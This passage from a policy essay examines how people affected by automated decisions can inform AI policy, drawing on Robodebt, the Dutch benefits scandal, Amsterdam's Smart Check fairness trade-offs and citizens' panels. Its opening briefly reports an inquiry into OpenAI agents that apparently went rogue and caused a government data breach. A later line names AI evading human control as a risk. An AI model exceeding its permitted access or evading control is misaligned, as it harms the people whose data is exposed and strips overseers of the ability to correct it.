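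Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It told the committee it would support mandatory reporting, which the Australian government was considering. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

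The committee could therefore hear about the breach only from the company responsible for it and the agency that had missed it. People whose details are in government systems couldn't have noticed the breach, so they had nothing to report. Policymakers can learn from affected people only if those people know they have been affected, which in cases like this requires a legal duty to notify them.

### What affected people could tell officials

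These people knew about some errors that officials could not have found in their own data. In a Robodebt case, the annual income could be correct to the dollar and the debt still false. The Detroit police had a match and a witness. In each case, the accused person could have supplied the missing fact, such as when they had lost a job or where they had been on the day of a theft.

People also experienced the combined effect of measures that separate offices saw one at a time. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled on the case of a Dutch mother and her three children, which De Dagelijkse Standaard described in *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. Over eight benefit years, the tax office had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 in childcare benefit, part of it rightly. It also deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare benefits,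 then seized part of her wages, leaving her with €1,359 a month. She said she had lost her home twice. An official who saw only one of these deductions might have thought it harsh but manageable.

They could also explain why a right to appeal didn't help. Dutch parents had the right to object, and Australians could go to a tribunal. But the Dutch tax office handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the officials who had made the first decision. In Australia, tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging while Robodebt was running. The tribunal didn't publish those decisions and the government didn't appeal against them, so each one helped a single claimant while the scheme continued for everyone else. Officials in the department could take a low number of appeals as evidence that most debts were correct.

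Finally, people reported harms that no agency was recording. The Dutch tax office counted the money it recovered, but not lost homes or the debts' effects on children. The government's scheme had paid the three children in The Hague fixed amounts of €6,000 to €8,000 each. The court regarded these payments as support rather than compensation for what the children had suffered, and held the state liable for that damage. It stressed that the case was exceptional, so other children can't automatically claim the same.

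### What testimony cannot show

One person's account can prove that a harm is possible, but it can't show how common it is. People who speak at an inquiry have usually realised what happened to them, can bear to talk about it and have found someone to help them. In Detroit, a suspect might never learn that the police had used facial recognition, and might even plead guilty without knowing. The number of known wrongful arrests is therefore a minimum. The audit of past cases may give a better estimate, if the police kept good enough records.

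Selection can also make a harm look more common than it is. In the Kenyan litigation, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. These diagnoses are strong evidence that the work can cause serious illness, but they don't show what share of all moderators are ill, because those with the worst symptoms may have been the most likely to sue.

People also can't always tell what caused their misfortune. Hundreds of Dutch families in the benefits scandal had children taken into care, and some parents, including the Deceunincks, saw a direct link. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made children more likely to be taken into care. This average doesn't prove any particular couple wrong, because the debts may have been decisive for some families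 but not others.

Governments can also make mistakes by accepting claims too readily. Waarmaarraar's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* cites a report in the newspaper NRC that the Dutch finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which delayed help for the others. The figure comes from seven people who worked closely on the assessments. The ministry did not expressly deny it, but said that nobody could give a well-founded number without reviewing every file. If the figure is right, it is nearly half of all recognised victims. After years of treating honest parents as fraudsters, officials may have been reluctant to question parents' claims for compensation.

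A random sample can often show how common an error is, once someone knows what to look for. In 2020, after parents, journalists and members of parliament had drawn attention to the label of malice or gross negligence, the Dutch government checked a sample of the cases. By 2020 standards, officials had applied the label without justification in 94% of them. The government could have checked the same sample in 2014, when the letters were already reaching the minister.

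## Methods for bringing affected people into policy, and where they fail

The Dutch parents found that a letter to a minister is a weak way to change a policy. Governments also have more organised ways to hear from the people a decision affects, such as public inquiries and reserved seats in a drafting group. These methods reach quite different people, but most can fail for the same reason, which is that officials are free to ignore what they hear.

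### Harmed people, the public and organisations

A woman who has received a false debt notice knows what she was told to pay, what the helpline told her and why she couldn't appeal in time. Someone picked at random probably knows none of this, but can say how many errors they would tolerate for cheaper or faster decisions. A union or rights group may know hundreds of cases and have a lawyer who can read a draft overnight. But its staff often haven't had the experience, and it also has to consider its members and funders.

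A minister who asks the general public what welfare claimants want may get a confident but wrong answer. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* presents a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions in the United States and Britain. Claimants were more opposed to the use of AI than non-claimants, and a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. Non-claimants overestimated how much accuracy claimants would give up for a faster decision, even when paid for good guesses.

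Choosing people by lot doesn't solve this, because even a large scandal affects a small part of the population. Robodebt took money from 381,000 people, about 1.5% of Australians. A purely random panel of 11 Australians would have had roughly a 15% chance of including at least one of them. A panel of 100 would have had a nearly 80% chance, but would probably have included only one or two.

| Method | Who takes part | The question | What happens to the answer | Main costs |
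|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public inquiry | People harmed and the officials responsible | What went wrong, and who knew? | A report, which the government may accept or reject | Lawyers, staff and months of hearings |
| Incident reporting | Anyone who notices a harm, or the company that caused it | What happened, when and to whom? | A regulator looks for patterns and may investigate | Staff to read and follow up reports |
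| Standing advisory council | Affected people and their advocates | What is wrong with this plan? | Formal advice, usually not binding | Members' time over several years |
| Citizens' panel | Members of the public chosen by lot | What should the policy be? | Recommendations to whoever set up the panel | Recruitment, facilitators and fees |
| Research by workers or communities | People studying their own conditions | They choose it themselves | They publish it, or use it in bargaining or in court | Training, time and sometimes a job |
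| Reserved places in a drafting group | Representatives of affected people | What should the text contain? | Their wording enters the negotiation | Travel, technical help and months of work |

### Inquiries and incident reports

An inquiry with legal powers can compare a victim's account with internal documents, but it usually comes late. The Robodebt commission began work nearly three years after the government stopped relying on income averaging alone.

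Incident reporting can start much earlier. British patients, for example, can report suspected side effects of a medicine directly to the regulator through the Yellow Card scheme. Several similar reports give the regulator a reason to investigate, even though no single report proves that a drug is dangerous. A scheme for automated decisions could work the same way. If an agency received ten reports of debts that claimants couldn't explain, it would know which cases to sample.

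A reporting scheme would work only if agencies first told people when a system had made a decision about them. It would still miss people who distrust the agency too much to report anything. Public databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap well, since they rely mostly on news reports.

### The People's Panel on AI

Organisers of a citizens' panel choose members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and so on. The members hear evidence, discuss it with the help of facilitators and make recommendations.

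Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the open letter about the summit's guest list, organised the People's Panel on AI, which met in London in the week of the Bletchley summit. The panel's 11 members were chosen by lot and attended the AI Fringe, a programme of talks and debates separate from the summit. The AI Fringe organisers wanted to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI and give a platform to communities underrepresented in such debates.

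Over four days, the members listened to speakers, questioned some of them and worked out seven recommendations. They wanted a global body for AI that would include citizens and independent experts as well as governments, and a British system of governance with citizens at its centre. They also asked for training to help workers adapt, and for a continuing national conversation about AI. These requests are broad, as might be expected when the members had four days to cover the whole subject.

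The panel also reviewed the week's events. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023), members were glad that speakers had discussed creative industries, education, jobs and elections, and that the Bletchley declaration had recognised the importance of AI safety. Ordinary people could evidently care about both present harms and frontier risks.

The panel presented its recommendations on 3 November, two days after the UK published the declaration and one day after the summit ended, so it could not affect the text. It had no official status, so no minister had to respond, and there is no sign that the government formally did. Two weeks later, the organisers asked readers of Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) to tell them where anyone was using the recommendations. They had found one mention, in a write-up of an event on AI and climate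 change.

The panel showed that a small group of people with no technical background could follow the debate and agree on a position within a week. It would have been much more useful if the government had commissioned it in the summer, before setting the summit's objectives, and had promised to reply in writing.

Even a leader's promise to act on citizens' proposals may not be enough to get them adopted. President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of France's citizens' convention on climate that their proposals would go forward "without filter", but his government later rejected or weakened several of them. The convention cost more than €5 million.

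*Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, from the University of Edinburgh, proposes a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI for Scotland. It cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. A permanent assembly could follow up on its advice, which a panel that disbands after four days can't do. But making an assembly permanent doesn't oblige anyone to act on its advice, as a standing council in Amsterdam discovered.

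### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers were already doing this, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

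The city was unusually careful. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender and nationality. Its design let people see how each characteristic affected the score. The city tested the model for bias, consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, and gave journalists the code.

It also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. Officials presented the plan in autumn 2021, about two years into the work, and held two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Its members argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. They also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control, according to the city's research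 platform, openresearch.amsterdam.

The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may have been right, but if the people a system is meant to treat fairly can't be persuaded to accept it, the city has learned something important about its legitimacy.

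The bias tests raised a question that the council was well placed to help answer, namely what "fair" should mean. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
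| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but on the last the model was wrong more often about Dutch applicants. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

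That choice leaves the groups unequal on another measure. The figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the city had reduced the share of all applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7% in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. When the share with nothing to investigate differs between groups, no technical adjustment can make all four measures equal as long as the model flags anyone wrongly. That difference may be partly unreal, since it depends on investigators' judgements.

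The developers then reweighted the training data, which changed how much the model learned from particular past cases. The results varied considerably from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Groups wrongly flagged more often | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals | The standard for comparison |
| First model, on applications from 2021–22 | Non-Dutch applicants (by 30%); people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often); men (by 14%) | The city did not use it on live cases |
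| Reweighted model, in tests | Men; almost no gap left between Western and non-Western nationalities | 20% more accurate than caseworkers, by the city's tests |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Women (by 22%); Dutch nationals; people with children | More investigations, and little or no improvement in finding real problems |

The model probably performed poorly in part because its threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports think the city could easily have raised the threshold. They found the reversal of the bias much harder to explain.

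The city's own account of the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first check and Lighthouse Reports says the city could no longer compare the model with that check. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists fairness and effectiveness among its advantages.

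In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because he couldn't rule out discrimination. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city had continued the project despite the advice of the people affected, and stopped it only after a disappointing test 20 months later. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

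The outcome only partly vindicates the council. Its members had warned of discrimination, but nobody seems to have predicted which groups the live model would treat worse. If the city had followed their advice in 2022, it would not have had the pilot's results. It has now gone back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased too. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, told the Pulitzer Center that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on this bias but has postponed it several times.

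In May 2026, a Dutch state commission urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Four years earlier, welfare recipients in Amsterdam had reached a similar conclusion about one system.

### Research by workers and communities

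People who do their own research can choose the question, whereas the Participation Council could only comment on the city's plan. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began in 2024, data workers in Kenya and several other countries study their own workplaces and publish the results. They can ask colleagues questions that an outside researcher might not think of, and learn things that colleagues would not tell a stranger.

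Researchers who use this method may break a confidentiality agreement or lose their jobs. Legal protection for people who report on working conditions would help reduce these risks. Officials can also dismiss the findings as campaigning, and an independent check of the methods would help prevent this.

Access to data is another obstacle, since the employer or agency usually holds the records. The journalists who investigated Smart Check partly solved this. Privacy law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. A claimants' group could do the same with some technical help, but it would have to trust the agency to run the tests honestly.

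### AIDS activists and the rules of drug trials

American AIDS activists began by protesting outside health agencies and later took part in the agencies' decisions. In the mid-1980s, patients could get experimental drugs only by joining a clinical trial, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took several years to approve a treatment. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute responsible for AIDS research, recalls in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that this rigid approach had worked well for other diseases but didn't suit HIV, because many patients would die before a trial ended.

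Activists from groups such as ACT UP drew attention with protests of more than 1,000 people, at the FDA in 1988 and at NIH in 1990. But protests alone didn't get them into discussions of trial design. In Steven Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), the sociologist describes how they made researchers take them seriously. An encyclopedia entry on the article, Joubert's *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, lists four tactics:

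- They learned the language of biomedicine.
- They presented themselves as the voice of everyone with AIDS or HIV.
- They joined political arguments to scientific ones, for example that trials made up mainly of middle-class white men could not represent all patients.
- They took sides in disputes that researchers were already having about how to run trials.

The last tactic gave the activists scientific allies. Some researchers wanted very strict trials, in which patients took no other medicines, while others preferred trials closer to ordinary practice. Activists had useful scientific information that came from patients. People desperate for treatment shared pills or secretly took other drugs, so a trial that looked strict on paper could produce unreliable data.

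According to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, pressure from the AIDS activist group ACT UP widened access to experimental treatments and sped up approval by two or more years. Federal agencies also brought patient representatives into their decision-making bodies. Activists later helped extend the official definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women.

Several things made this possible. The gay and lesbian movement had already built organisations, and some activists had the education and free time to study immunology. They faced one disease and a few agencies with clear authority. Researchers also needed patients to enrol in trials and follow their rules, which gave patients leverage. A benefits office doesn't need its claimants' cooperation in the same way, and many people subject to an algorithm can't refuse it.

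This success still left people out. *Advancing the inclusion of pregnant and lactating populations in HIV PrEP research* reports that only 1,151 of the 14,799 participants (about 8%) in the main federal AIDS trials network in 1992 were women. Most Americans with AIDS at the time were men, which explains part of the figure, but the FDA had also recommended in 1977 that early drug trials exclude women who could become pregnant. People who injected drugs also had less access to trials. Within the movement, the activists who became experts formed a group of insiders and grew apart from the other activists.

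The activists could also be wrong, or at least disagree with each other. Faster approval meant doctors prescribed drugs on less evidence. By 1994, some treatment activists were asking the FDA to require a larger trial of a new drug before approving it, while others still wanted the drug as soon as possible.

### Common failures and possible remedies

Organisers often consult people after making the main decision. HIV researchers still do this, despite their field's history. *Community engagement group model in basic and biomedical research*, an account of an American programme seeking a cure, explains that because of funding deadlines, trial plans are often nearly complete before community members see them. The programme responded by putting a community representative on the team that writes the trial plan. A government could do the same when it designs an algorithm. It could also require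 officials to answer the advisory council's objections in writing before starting a live test, which would at least have given Amsterdam's council reasons.

Unpaid work favours people who can afford it. As a hypothetical example, paying 15 council members €40 an hour for 30 hours each would cost €18,000, about half of what Amsterdam paid Deloitte. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for not paying members on a project of this size. Organisers need to check the benefit rules before paying anyone, because a benefits office may treat the fee as income and reduce the claimant's benefit.

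People who have been through something terrible may have to describe it again to each new body. A Dutch parent could have told the same story to the tax office, the ombudsman, a parliamentary committee and a compensation interviewer. An official could record the account once and, if the person agrees, share it with other bodies. Organisers can also offer counselling, accept written evidence, and ask people what should change as well as what happened. These are sensible precautions, but there is little evidence on how well they work in policy meetings.

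When a host invites one person to represent a group, that person must either claim to speak for the whole group or admit that they can't. The AIDS activists claimed to speak for everyone, which helped them politically but hid the people they knew least about. A host could instead offer several places, let organisations of affected people fill them, and record disagreements between representatives. This takes longer, and some groups have no organisation to choose representatives.

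A company or government may use participation mainly as publicity. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They pointed out that users already do unpaid work for AI companies when their clicks and corrections improve a system, and that a company can call this participation even though users have no say in it. They also criticised short consultations that give a product credibility without giving participants lasting influence. Their remedies included recognising participation as work and keeping a public record of projects in which it had failed.

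These grounds don't justify dismissing every company project. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the result. It later added one principle, on disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model, a modest change but one that outsiders can identify. A fair test for any such project is whether the organiser can name something it changed and something it refused to change, and explain the refusal.

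### Harms that have no victims yet

There hasn't been a pandemic that an AI model helped to cause, so nobody can testify about one. To judge how likely such a pandemic is, governments need tests of what models can do, experiments with people using them, and forecasts. Neither a panel of affected people nor a panel chosen by lot can replace these.

Experience can still help when a future harm would resemble a past one. Hospital staff who have worked through a cyberattack know which services fail first and how long patients can wait. In Amsterdam, people with long experience of the welfare system warned of discrimination before the model had processed a live application, but only testing showed which groups it disadvantaged.

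Public input helps least with risks that have no close precedent, such as an AI system that evades human control. On these risks, members of the public can contribute mainly on questions of value, such as how much risk a country should accept for faster medical research. They first need an honest account of the probabilities, including how much experts disagree. If a host asks them to vote on the probabilities instead, their answer will probably reflect recent news coverage.

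### What a summit host could do

| Stage | What the host could do | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Read inquiry findings and incident reports, and ask affected groups for topics, before fixing the objectives | Indirect: affected people knew of errors that officials had missed, but this is untested at a summit |
| Choosing the guests | Let organisations of affected people fill several places, and pay for travel and time | Partial: travel funding brought 52 people to New Delhi, but its effect on decisions is unknown |
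| Preparing them | Provide briefings and an independent technical adviser | Some: the AIDS activists and the environmental cases both point this way |
| Drafting | Reserve places in the drafting group, or share the draft while its wording can still change | The best available: outsiders' influence on specific wording in the disability and landmine treaties |
| Judging frontier risks | Rely on tests and forecasts for probabilities, and ask a citizens' panel how much risk is acceptable | A proposal: it follows from what each group can know |
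| Holding the meeting | Let the panel report to ministers before they settle the text | A proposal: the People's Panel showed only that such a group can do the work |
| Following up | Answer each recommendation in writing, and report at the next summit on what happened | A proposal, though a cheap one |

Affected people can no longer help choose the question for the Geneva summit, but they can still be included in the later steps. A host doesn't need to ask any other government before paying for travel, appointing a technical adviser or promising written replies. Sharing the draft is harder because some delegations may insist on confidentiality, but Switzerland could publish its own first proposal for the text and invite comments before negotiations begin.
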